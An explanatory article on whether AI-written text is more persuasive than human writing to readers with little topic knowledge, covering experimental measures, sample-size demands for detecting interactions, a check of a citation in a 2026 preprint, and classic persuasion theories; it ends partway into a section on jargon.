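# Whether AI-written text persuades people who know little about a topic more than human-written text does

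## The claim and where it comes from

Researchers have studied how far AI-written text changes what its readers believe. A common claim in this field is that AI-written text is more convincing than human-written text to people who know little about the topic, and that social media makes this worse because it shows people many topics they know little about.

Suppose a tank at a chemical plant leaks, and a nearby resident who has never studied chemistry reads two posts about it, one by a toxicologist and one by a language model. Both say that the tap water is safe and mention concentrations, exposure limits and how quickly the substance breaks down. She can't check any of this herself. If the claim is right, the model's post will, on average, persuade readers like her more than the toxicologist's post will. This is separate from whether either post is accurate.

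### Language models and experiments

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, by repeatedly predicting missing or upcoming words. Developers then train it further, for example by rewarding it for outputs that people prefer (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). To produce text, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word fragment or symbol), draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats the process until the response is complete (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026, *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*). The resulting text is fluent and plausible but may be wrong, and a reader who knows no chemistry, for example, has little chance of telling whether a text about chemistry is correct.

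To find out which post changes more minds, researchers would run a randomised experiment. They might recruit 900 people and randomly assign 300 to read the toxicologist's post, 300 to read the model's, and 300, the control group, to read a text on an unrelated subject. Everyone would then rate the safety of the tap water from 0 to 100. Because the assignment is random, the three groups should be alike on average in every other respect, including how much chemistry they know. Any difference between their ratings would then come from the texts or from chance.

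Say the control group averages 50, the toxicologist's readers 56 and the model's readers 58. Each post's persuasive effect is its readers' average minus the control group's, so 6 percentage points (pp) for the toxicologist and 8 pp for the model. The AI advantage is the model's effect minus the toxicologist's, or 2 pp.

A different 900 people would have given slightly different averages, which is why researchers report a confidence interval around an estimate. If the experiment were repeated many times and a 95% confidence interval calculated each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, AI had an advantage of 6.0 percentage points over human persuaders in conversations where the humans reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or reflective listening than on facts. The 95% interval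 ran from 4.4 to 7.6. The whole interval is above zero, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If it had run from −1 to 13, the same 6-point estimate would have been compatible with no advantage.

Researchers who preregister a study record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. This matters most for claims about particular kinds of reader. A team can split its participants by age, education, party or knowledge of the topic, and if it tries enough splits, one of them will probably show a striking gap by chance. A gap between readers who know more and less about the topic is therefore stronger evidence if the team planned that split in advance.

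### Three separate claims

The case of the two posts makes it easy to run three claims together.

General susceptibility is the claim that any message, whoever wrote it, persuades people with little topic knowledge more than people with a lot. Topic knowledge here means what a reader knows about the subject before reading, not general education or knowledge of AI. The woman near the plant might be easy to convince because she knows too little to question a confident post, and that would help the toxicologist's post as much as the model's.

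The second claim is that, across all readers, AI persuades better than humans do (an "AI advantage"). This could be true even if chemists and non-chemists respond the same way.

The third claim is about a difference by knowledge, meaning that AI's lead over human writers is larger among less informed readers than among better informed ones. Written out, with $A$ for the effect of the AI text, $H$ for the effect of the human text, and the subscripts for less and better informed readers:

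$$\text{difference by knowledge} = (A_{\text{less}} - H_{\text{less}}) - (A_{\text{better}} - H_{\text{better}})$$

Each claim can be true without the other two. The table gives four invented sets of results, in percentage points, for an experiment with equal numbers of less informed and better informed readers.

| What is true in the example | AI text, less informed | Human text, less informed | AI text, better informed | Human text, better informed | AI advantage overall | Difference by knowledge |
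|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General susceptibility only | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| AI advantage only | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Difference by knowledge only | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| General susceptibility and AI advantage, but AI leads by more among the better informed | 12 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2.5 | −1 |

In the third row, AI-written text is more persuasive than human-written text for uninformed readers and less persuasive for informed ones. The two differences cancel out in the overall average, and neither group is easier to persuade in general.

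The fourth row is probably the easiest to misread. The AI text has an effect of 12 pp among people with no chemistry and 7 pp among people with some, while the human text has effects of 10 pp and 4 pp. People with no chemistry are therefore more susceptible to both texts, and AI's lead is slightly larger among people who know some chemistry (3 pp against 2 pp). A team that tested only the AI text would have missed this, and might well have concluded that AI is especially persuasive to the uninformed.

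In the same row, the common claim that "AI text convinces poorly informed readers more than human text does" is literally true, since 12 is more than 10. It is also true in the second row, where knowledge makes no difference to anything. If AI text has the same advantage with everyone, the claim is true of poorly informed readers and equally true of experts. The claim describes something particular to poorly informed readers only if the difference by knowledge is above zero.

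So evidence for one claim can't be used as evidence for another. For instance, Bengio and colleagues conclude that in experiments AI systems are often at least as effective as non-expert humans at changing people's views. This is relevant to whether AI has an advantage, but it doesn't show which readers account for that advantage.

It is also harder to measure how much AI's advantage differs between people who know little about a topic and people who know more. Each group's advantage has to be estimated separately, from only some of the participants. If the two groups are equal in size and their answers vary by similar amounts, the confidence interval for the difference is twice as wide as the interval for the overall advantage in the same experiment, so researchers would need four times as many participants to estimate it as precisely. An experiment can therefore be large enough to show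 that AI text persuades better overall but too small to show much about whether its advantage depends on knowledge.

### The citation behind the claim

The claim appears in a January 2026 preprint, *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (Li, Chen and Demartini, 2026), in a review of earlier research that precedes a laboratory experiment with 30 university students. Li and colleagues argue that findings about social bots, automated social media accounts that distribute text written by people, probably don't apply to generative AI. They give three reasons: AI text is of higher quality than the repetitive posts of bots, there is no substantial evidence that most social media users are averse to generative AI, and AI-generated content "is more convincing to insufficiently knowledgeable individuals". They cite Lund et al. (2023) for the third reason.

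The review then adds, without a separate citation, that real-life social media would amplify the phenomenon because users there encounter a wider range of topics and news.

"More convincing" is ambiguous here. It could mean that AI text convinces people who know little about a topic more than it convinces knowledgeable people, which would be general susceptibility applied to AI text. It could also mean more convincing than human writing, or than the output of bots, which the paragraph is about. A few pages earlier, Li and colleagues seem to make the general point: people who know little about a subject have difficulty evaluating messages critically and rely more on surface signals. Straight after the sentence on social media, they cite Johnson and colleagues (2023) for the suggestion that specialists can recognise AI misinformation in their own discipline. Together, these passages suggest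 that AI has a particular power over non-specialists, which is the third claim and the one that most needs a source.

The only 2023 paper in the reference list with Lund as first author is *Information Literacy, Data Literacy, Privacy Literacy, and ChatGPT*, by Lund, Agbaji and Teel. They surveyed adults in four counties of northern Texas in late 2022, when ChatGPT was only weeks old. They wanted to know whether people who are good at finding information, handling data and protecting their privacy are also keener to see their community adopt a new technology, with ChatGPT as the example.

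They recruited through social media and flyers in public libraries, and 130 of the 136 returned questionnaires were complete. Ten of the 50 questions covered background, such as age, education and internet use. The other 40 made up four scales of ten questions each, scored from 1 to 5: interest in ChatGPT for the community, information literacy, data literacy and privacy literacy. The interest scale included statements such as "I think ChatGPT would be a useful resource for my community."

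Interest was high overall, with an average of 4.1. It was lowest among people with a high school education or less, who averaged 3.4, compared with 4.2 in each of the three groups with more education. The 3.4 is a rough figure because only 13 of the 130 respondents were in that group, while 101 had at least a four-year degree. In the regression that included all the variables, interest was about 0.64 points higher for each additional point of information literacy and about 0.45 points higher for each additional point of privacy literacy. Data literacy had no significant relationship with interest, which surprised Lund and colleagues because ChatGPT is a product of data science.

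Lund and colleagues did not test persuasion. They gave respondents no persuasive text, whether written by AI or by humans, and did not measure opinions before and after a message. They also did not measure topic knowledge. For example, a chemist who never reads privacy policies would lose points on the privacy scale but still know how a leaking tank can affect a water supply.

The survey isn't evidence against the claim either. The more literate respondents were keener on ChatGPT, but that doesn't show that AI convinces better informed people more, because wanting a tool for one's town is different from being persuaded by what it writes.

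The claim does not appear anywhere in the authors' manuscript, including the discussion. The discussion covers age, ethnicity, gender, education and place of residence, and includes recommendations for education programmes for different groups and a warning that the sample was mostly Hispanic, male and highly educated. The closest questionnaire items are about trust in information generally, such as whether respondents are always sceptical of what they encounter and whether they find it hard to choose between statistics and the word of people they trust. These items count towards the literacy scores and don't mention AI text.

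The manuscript's literature review comes closest to the claim. Lund and colleagues summarise a 2019 study in which people with higher information literacy were better at identifying false news, and a 2014 mathematical model in which rumours spread less widely through more educated populations. Both fit loosely with the idea that some people are easier to mislead in general, but they came out years before ChatGPT and concern general skills and schooling, whereas the claim is about knowledge of a particular topic.

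Li and colleagues may have had these passages in mind, or they may have meant to cite another paper, but both explanations are guesses. Lund was first author of at least one other article on ChatGPT in 2023, about AI-written research papers and the ethics of scholarly publishing.

The Texas survey is cited for the claim but neither supports nor refutes it. AI's lead over human writers may well be largest among readers who know little about the topic, but showing this would take other evidence. Ideally, that evidence would come from experiments in which researchers measure what people know about a topic beforehand, randomly assign them AI or human text, and compare AI's lead among those who know little with its lead among those who know more.

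## What persuasion studies measure

Researchers running these experiments have to decide what counts as persuasion, how to identify people who know little about the topic, and which human writing to compare the AI text with. They make these choices differently, which probably explains some of the disagreement between their results.

### Attitudes, beliefs and decisions

Most experiments measure attitudes. Participants rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a statement such as "College athletes should be paid salaries", read a text that argues for it, and rate it again. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 readers did this for five statements each, reading one paragraph per statement. People wrote two of the paragraphs and AI wrote two, and all four took a position on the statement. The fifth was an off-topic control. Each attitude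 score came from three questions, which makes it less noisy than a single answer.

The control matters because answers can change for reasons unrelated to the text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, asked 1,601 Americans about one of four policies before and after they read an AI-written message of about 100 words. Support rose by 9.7 points on average. Every participant read a persuasive message, so some of the rise may have come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to see rather than from persuasion. The main comparison, between groups who read the same message under different author labels, doesn't have this problem.

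An average effect of 6 percentage points also doesn't show how the change was spread across readers. Every reader could have moved by 6 points, or one in ten could have moved by 60 while the rest didn't move. A reader who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, however good the text is.

Researchers can check whether a factual belief is correct, which they can't do with support for a policy. If they ask the woman near the chemical plant how likely her tap water is to be safe, they can compare her answer with the truth and see whether a post informed or misled her. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that in a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it didn't measure whether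 AI persuades better than people do.

Some researchers count switched decisions, such as the share of a policy's opponents who support it after reading the text. This is closer to a vote or a purchase, but it misses changes that don't cross the midpoint. On a scale from 0 to 100, a reader who goes from 48 to 52 has switched, while one who goes from 5 to 45 hasn't. The same text will therefore switch more people in a group that starts near the midpoint than in one that starts far from it, even if it moves both groups by the same number of points.

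### Perceived and actual persuasion

Asking readers how convincing a text is takes less work than measuring whether it changes their views, because researchers don't need to measure those views beforehand and each reader can rate many texts. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, for example, participants rated statements such as "This ad was convincing" and "This ad grabbed my attention" from 1 to 7.

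Researchers have long disputed whether these ratings predict actual persuasion. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. They concluded that ratings are useful for choosing between messages before a campaign. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* found that data on messages that appeal to fear fit better with the view that ratings influence persuasion than with the view that persuasion influences ratings.

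*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* summarizes the debate and reports critics' objection that a correlation between individuals doesn't justify a conclusion about messages. Suppose three people read the model's post about the leaking tank. They rate its persuasiveness at 40, 60 and 80 and change their views by 2, 6 and 10 points. Three others read the toxicologist's post, rate it at 30, 50 and 70, and change their views by 4, 8 and 12 points. Across all six people, higher ratings go with larger changes (the correlation is 0.83). Yet the model's post has the higher average rating, 60 against 50, and the smaller average effect, 6 points against 8, so anyone who chose between the posts by their ratings would choose the less persuasive one.

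Readers' ratings of how persuasive a message is often seem to be a poor guide to its actual effect. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages. The message rated more persuasive was also more effective in 58% of them, which was not significantly better than chance. The ratings may depend more on the reader than on the text. A smoker who already plans to quit is likely to call an anti-smoking advert convincing and is also likely to quit, even if the advert does nothing.

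The differences that ratings would have to detect are also small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, found that the choice between two message designs typically has a correlation of only about 0.10 with persuasiveness.

Newer evidence supports ratings more strongly. *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of adverts against vaping. The adverts that participants rated as more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. This counts against the critics of ratings, but adverts against vaping differ greatly from arguments about policy or chemistry. If readers rate AI text as more convincing than human text, that is some evidence that it changes more minds, but much weaker evidence than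 a measured change. The same applies to studies in which laypeople and specialists rate AI-written answers.

### Actions and lasting effects

People who change their minds don't necessarily act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models try to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Signing rates in the two experiments were 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points higher than among control participants, who chatted with AI about a neutral subject.

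The researchers also tested whether the versions of the AI persuader that changed attitudes most produced the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the other. With so few versions, a moderate relationship is still possible, since the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.05 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5. However, the results for individual strategies also suggest little relationship. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

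Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas signing rose mostly among people who already had. Hackenburg and colleagues relate this to the distinction between persuading people and mobilising them. The difference in effect between people who know little about a cause and people who know more could therefore depend on whether a study measures attitudes or actions, for example if those who know more are more likely to support the cause already.

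Behavioural measures are also limited because the actions usually require little of participants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Linch doubts that such small sums reveal much about ordinary donations.

Most studies measure effects within minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* surveyed participants again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But not everyone answers a second survey, and those who do have read and heard many other things in between.

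All this makes it hard to combine studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and humans from seven studies. Eight measured attitudes or support for a policy, one measured what people intended to do, one measured whether people complied with the persuader in a quiz, and two measured only perceived persuasiveness. The meta-analysis put these on one scale by dividing each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers are spread. But a difference of 0.2 standard deviations may still reflect changed opinions in one study and only higher ratings of the text's persuasiveness in another.

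### Who counts as less informed

The simplest way to measure topic knowledge is to ask people to rate their own. Before presenting the message, Gallegos and colleagues asked participants how knowledgeable they felt about the topic, with five possible answers from "I am an expert on this topic" to "I have little to no knowledge about this topic."

Asking people to rate their own knowledge takes seconds and works for any subject, but people who feel knowledgeable don't always know much. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (2010), a meta-analysis of education and workplace training, found that people's ratings of their own knowledge were only moderately related to what they had learned, and more closely related to how motivated and satisfied they were.

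In *Radiation knowledge and anxiety levels among residents*, a survey of 751 people near a nuclear power unit, self-rated knowledge did not consistently match test scores. Average scores rose from 1 among people who called themselves ignorant to 3 among the "not very knowledgeable" and 5 among the "moderate", then fell to 4 among the "quite knowledgeable" and 3 among the "very knowledgeable". Only 12 people called themselves "very knowledgeable", so that group's average is rough. Still, a researcher who split these residents by self-rating would have put some of the wrong people among the better informed.

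Random mistakes in sorting people by knowledge make the difference between the groups look smaller. If 20% of the people in each group belong in the other one, a true difference of 5 percentage points will appear as 3.

People's mistakes about how much they know may not be random. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023), in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, surveyed more than 2,000 UK adults about genetics. People with strongly positive or strongly negative attitudes were more confident that they understood the science, but this confidence was justified only among the most positive. So a group of self-declared experts will include some people who know little and have firm opinions. If these people are hard to persuade, their opinions may be the reason.

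A quiz avoids this problem. Of the climate studies covered in *Measuring climate knowledge*, 66 tested knowledge without asking for a self-rating, 23 did both, and three relied on self-rating alone. Researchers who use quizzes have to allow for guessing, since someone who knows nothing will get about six of 12 true-or-false questions right. Scores also depend on the choice of questions. A resident may know what an exposure limit is but not the boiling point of the chemical in the tank, and only the exposure limit helps her judge a post about her water. Taking a quiz just before reading the text might also make readers more critical than they would be on social media.

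Researchers can compare people by professional training, for example toxicologists with everyone else. Toxicologists clearly know more about toxicology, but they are expensive to recruit in large numbers. They also differ from other people in other ways, such as their practice in reading technical arguments.

Researchers can choose topics that hardly anyone knows about. Gallegos and colleagues used policies that are not widely discussed, such as geoengineering and importing drugs, because people with weak opinions are easier to persuade. An experiment like this can show how persuasive AI is when most readers know little, but not whether its advantage is smaller among better informed readers, because there are hardly any to compare them with. Adding a well-known topic doesn't quite solve this, because people tend to have already taken sides on well-known topics.

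With all of these methods, researchers randomly assign the text but not how much readers know about the topic, and readers who know more may also differ in age, interests and earlier opinions. In the survey by Fonseca and colleagues, for example, people who rated their understanding higher were on average younger, more educated and more left-wing. If AI's advantage were larger among older people for reasons unrelated to knowledge, it might also look larger among less informed people.

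AI could have a larger advantage among people who know little about a topic without their lack of knowledge being the cause. To show that it is the cause, researchers have to account for other characteristics, such as age and prior attitude. They can do this in the analysis only for characteristics they have measured, and they have to let AI's advantage vary with each one. A more direct approach would be to teach a random half of the participants some chemistry before they read anything. However, a ten-minute lesson can teach only a little, and it might itself change people's opinions about the water.

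### Calculating the difference by knowledge

Once researchers have an outcome and a measure of knowledge, they can calculate the AI text's advantage over the human text among less informed readers and subtract its advantage among better informed ones. For the two posts about the leak, the table gives invented average ratings, from 0 to 100, of how safe readers thought the tap water was after reading.

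| | Control text | Toxicologist's post | Model's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers with no chemistry | 44 | 54 | 57 |
| Readers with some chemistry | 56 | 60 | 63 |

Both posts have a larger effect on readers with no chemistry background than on readers with some. The toxicologist's post has an effect of 10 percentage points on the first group and 4 on the second, while the model's post has an effect of 13 and 7. The model's lead is 3 points in both groups, so the difference in its lead between them is (57 − 54) − (63 − 60) = 0.

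That last calculation doesn't need the control column, because subtracting the same control average from both posts' scores wouldn't change the difference between them. A study without a control group can therefore measure AI's advantage and how it varies with knowledge, but not general susceptibility, because it wouldn't show that readers with no chemistry started at 44.

The scale's upper limit can also create an apparent difference between readers who know more and those who know less. If readers who knew some chemistry had started at 92, both posts might have taken them close to 100. The AI-written post's lead would then have shrunk for lack of room on the scale, and knowledge would have seemed to protect people from AI.

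### How many readers a test needs

Statisticians call it an interaction when the size of an effect depends on something else, in this case how much people know about the topic. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2023) calculates how many more participants a study needs to detect an interaction than to detect an overall effect.

Suppose $N$ people take part, half read AI text and half read human text, and half of each group are less informed. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the ratings within each group. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is then

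$$\text{SE}_{\text{advantage}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The second is twice the first because the calculation uses four averages, each from a quarter of the participants, in place of two averages that each use half. The chance of detecting an effect depends on its size divided by its standard error. If the overall AI advantage is $D$ and the difference by knowledge is $r$ times as large, the sample $N'$ that gives the same chance of detecting the difference has to satisfy

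$$\frac{rD\sqrt{N'}}{4\sigma} = \frac{D\sqrt{N}}{2\sigma}, \quad \text{so} \quad N' = \frac{4}{r^2}\,N$$

Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed 500 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point difference between an AI label and a human label. If ratings vary by about as much when the texts themselves differ, 1,000 readers would be enough to detect an overall AI advantage of the same size. The table shows how many readers it would take to detect a difference in that advantage between people who know more and less about the topic.

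| AI advantage, less informed (pp) | AI advantage, better informed (pp) | Difference by knowledge (pp) | r | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 3.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 16,000 |
| 3.375 | 2.625 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 64,000 |

*Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives figures for medical trials that follow the same pattern. The sample needed to detect an interaction rises from 664 to 2,656 if the interaction is half as large, and to 10,624 if it is a quarter as large.

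If AI-written text has an advantage only among people who know little about a topic, that is fairly easy to test, because an experiment that can detect AI's overall advantage can detect this too. It seems more plausible that AI-written text has an advantage with all readers and a somewhat larger one with the less informed, but testing that takes far more readers.

Small studies of the milder version rarely find a statistically significant difference, and they exaggerate it when they do. With 1,000 readers and a true difference of 1.5 percentage points, the chance of a significant result is about 10%. Gelman calculates that significant estimates in this situation are on average more than three times the true value, or about 5 percentage points here.

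Comparing people who know a lot about a topic with people who know little takes even more participants when one group is much smaller. In the radiation survey, only 69 of the 751 people called themselves quite or very knowledgeable. With that split, a study would need about three times as many participants as with equal groups.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns that people often mistakenly conclude that an interaction exists because one effect is statistically significant and the other isn't. For example, if AI leads by 4 pp among less informed readers (95% interval 1 to 7) and by 2 pp among better informed readers (95% interval −1 to 5), only the first lead is significant. But the difference between the two leads is 2 pp, with a 95% interval from about −2.2 to 6.2. Because that interval includes zero, these results don't establish that AI's advantage depends on how informed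 readers are.

### The choice of comparison

How much more persuasive AI appears depends on which humans it is compared with. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI's lead was 8.2 percentage points over ordinary online workers and 4.6 points over elite debaters. Online workers paid by the hour are a reasonable stand-in for casual social media users, but a poor one for experts such as toxicologists. On an obscure topic, these workers may know as little as their readers, so AI's lead over them could reflect their lack of knowledge.

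The format also matters. Everyone who reads a static message sees the same words, and a reader who doesn't understand a term has to skip it or look it up. In a dialogue, she can ask what it means, and the persuader can answer her particular doubts. Hackenburg and colleagues' petition conversations averaged seven minutes, much longer than most people spend on a post. Results from dialogues are therefore weak evidence about posts in a feed, even when the topic and the AI model are the same.

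Researchers also have to decide whether to equalise length, because AI can write several hundred words in the time a person takes to write fifty. An experiment that equalises length tests which text is more persuasive at that length, while one that lets each write as much as they like tests the texts readers would actually encounter, including any effect of length. A difference between readers who know little about the topic and those who know more could appear in only one of these experiments, for instance if longer texts impress mainly people who can't check them.

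Finally, readers may or may not know who wrote the text. Gallegos and colleagues showed everyone the same kind of AI-written message and attributed it to an expert AI model, attributed it to a human policy expert or left it unlabelled. Support rose by 9.4 points with the AI label, 10.7 with the human label and 9.4 with no label, and none of the differences between the groups was significant. Self-rated knowledge of the topic didn't significantly change the effect of the labels either, although an experiment of this size could easily have missed a small difference. Both labels described the author as an expert, so the result may not hold for a plain "AI-generated" tag. Among readers who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

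## What theories of persuasion predict about knowledge

Long before language models existed, psychologists and political scientists developed two main accounts of how knowledge affects persuasion. In one, knowledge determines whether readers judge a message by its arguments or by its surface features. In the other, knowledge makes people more likely to take in a message but less likely to accept it.

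### Arguments and cues

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, assume that people want to hold correct opinions but can't examine every message. They use "elaboration" to mean thinking carefully about the arguments in a message in light of what else one knows about the issue. How much a reader elaborates depends on her motivation and ability. Her motivation depends partly on whether the issue affects her. Her ability depends partly on how much she knows about the topic, whether the text is understandable, and whether she is distracted.

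A reader with enough motivation and ability takes the "central route": she weighs the arguments and changes her mind if they hold up. If she lacks either, any change comes through the "peripheral route", from cues that let her form an opinion without weighing the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo's diagram of their model lists expert sources and the number of arguments among these cues. Cues matter more when a reader examines the arguments less.

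They compare this to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and relates each question to what he remembers. The other understands the questions but doesn't know the material, so he uses rules such as "a" is seldom the right answer. The woman near the chemical plant is like the second student, except that she probably cares a lot about her tap water. She would like to check the exposure limits but can't, so she may judge the post by how many figures it contains or whether its writer sounds like a toxicologist.

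Knowing little about a topic doesn't necessarily make someone easier to persuade in general. A chemist should be more open than someone who knows little chemistry to a good argument in a short, plain post, and less open to a bad argument in a long, impressive one. But the chemist's knowledge can also bias him, because if most of it supports one side, he will find it easier to think of points for that side.

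Petty and Cacioppo also expect opinions that rest on cues to fade sooner and to predict behaviour less well. If so, an experiment that measures opinions only within minutes of reading could exaggerate how much uninformed readers change in the long run compared with informed ones.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) propose one route to persuasion instead of two. They treat both an argument and a writer's expertise as evidence for a conclusion. Knowledge would still matter, because readers can use only the evidence whose relevance they understand.

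### How knowledge helps readers argue back

Informed readers may be harder to persuade because they can think of more objections. Wood (1982), in *Retrieval of Attitude-Relevant Information From Memory*, tested this with psychology students at the University of Massachusetts. She gave them two minutes to list their beliefs about preserving the environment, and also asked them to list times they had done something related to it. A week or two later, 65 of them read an interview in which a biology student argued against preservation, saying, for example, that it harms the economy. On average, these 65 students had started out strongly in favour of preservation.

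Students who had listed few beliefs and few actions ended up at 5.7 on a 15-point scale, where higher numbers meant more agreement with the interview. Those who had listed many of both ended up at 3.3. Both figures allow for differences in starting opinions.

Wood also asked the students to write down their thoughts about the interview. Those who had recalled many actions wrote 2.6 objections on average, compared with 1.4 among those who had recalled few, and they wrote about half as many favourable thoughts. When Wood accounted for the number of objections, the relationship between recall and opinion change became weaker but didn't disappear, so objections seem to explain only some of the resistance.

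How much students could recall about abortion didn't predict how much they changed their minds about preservation, so the lists probably measured something specific to the topic and not just good memory. But listing times when they recycled doesn't test students' knowledge of environmental science. Students who recalled more actions also felt more involved in the issue and were slightly more in favour of preservation to begin with, and either difference could have made them resist persuasion.

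Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, went further and varied the message. They sorted 120 students in Milwaukee into three groups by how much they could recall about preservation, then randomly gave each student one of four versions of an interview against it. The strong versions drew on sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, and the weak ones on sources such as a friend's father on the board of a car company. Every version made the same number of arguments, three, using about 160 words for each in the long versions and about 75 in the short ones, with essentially the same information.

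The table shows the students' average opinions afterwards, again on a 15-point scale where higher numbers mean more agreement with the interview. The average before reading was 2.2. Each figure is a simple average of two published group means.

| Amount recalled | Long versions | Short versions | Strong versions | Weak versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| A moderate amount | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
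| A lot | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Length made a difference of 1.5 points among students who recalled little and almost none among those who recalled a lot. Strong arguments worked better than weak ones by about 1.1 points among students who recalled a lot. Weak arguments did slightly better among those who recalled little, but the difference was not significant.

Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks in the table. The effect of length did not differ significantly between the three groups, and the difference in the effect of argument strength fell just short of significance. Each combination of recall, length and strength had only 8 to 14 students, which is very few for estimating an interaction.

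The results also suggest that the text affects how easily uninformed readers are persuaded. After the long, weak interview, agreement averaged 5.9 among students who recalled little and 2.9 among those who recalled a lot. After the short, strong one, the averages were 3.6 and 4.0, so the better informed students agreed slightly more.

Students who recalled little noticed the difference in quality. They gave the strong versions about 10.5 out of 15 for validity, a score that included how convincing the message was, and the weak versions about 6.4. But the strong versions didn't change their opinions more than the weak ones did, so for these students, ratings were a poor guide to a message's effect.

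### Receiving a message and accepting it

A message can't persuade people who never take it in. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, traces the idea of persuasion as a two-step process to work by the psychologist William McGuire in 1968. Zaller, a political scientist, made it the core of his 1992 book on public opinion. People first have to receive a message, which means both coming across it and understanding it, and then they accept or reject it:

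$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{receive}) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{receive})$$

Knowledge affects the two steps in opposite ways. People who know a lot about a subject are more likely to read about it and to follow what they read, but they are also better able to see what is wrong with a message or how it conflicts with their values. The people most likely to change their minds may therefore be those in the middle, as in this invented example:

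| Knowledge | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting once received | Chance of change | Chance of change if everyone receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.2 |

In this example, the people who know least are the hardest to persuade in everyday life because four out of five of them never receive the message. When researchers put the text in front of everyone in an experiment, nearly all of them receive it, and the same people become the easiest to persuade. An experiment can therefore mislead us about who is most persuadable on social media, where people can scroll past subjects they don't follow.

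It is often reasonable to assume that nearly everyone in an experiment receives the message. In the 1985 experiment, the students who had recalled least about preservation could afterwards summarise an average of 2.5 of the three arguments, compared with 2.7 for those who had recalled most. But those arguments were easy to follow. If only half of the low-knowledge readers in the table understood a technical text, their chance of changing their minds would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, below the middle group's 0.6.

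In Zaller's theory, knowledge makes people resist only messages that conflict with their values. Informed people should be more likely than others to accept a message that fits their values. His "political awareness" is broader than topic knowledge, since someone can follow politics closely without knowing any chemistry.

*The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) tested both steps with interviews of 3,609 voters during the 1988 Canadian election, which was mostly about a free trade agreement with the United States. The first step held up well, with 65% of the most politically aware third of voters knowing where the parties stood on ties with the United States, against 30% of the least aware third. The second step did not hold up, because among voters who knew the parties' positions, greater awareness didn't strengthen the link between their predispositions and their opinion of the agreement.

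Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that when an issue is hotly debated, anyone who receives the parties' messages can relate them to their own values. They acknowledge that one election can't settle the matter. Zaller still defended the core of his model in 2012, though he thought his book had overstated the importance of the kind of opinion it explains. For the question of AI text, the theory's claim that uninformed people receive fewer messages is safer than its claim that they accept more of the messages they do receive.

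### Jargon, neuroscience and easy science

Technical language, like length, might impress readers who can't check what a text says. Psychologists have tested this too, using explanations written by people. Most of these experiments measured how satisfying readers found an explanation, which is closer to perceived persuasiveness than to a change of mind.

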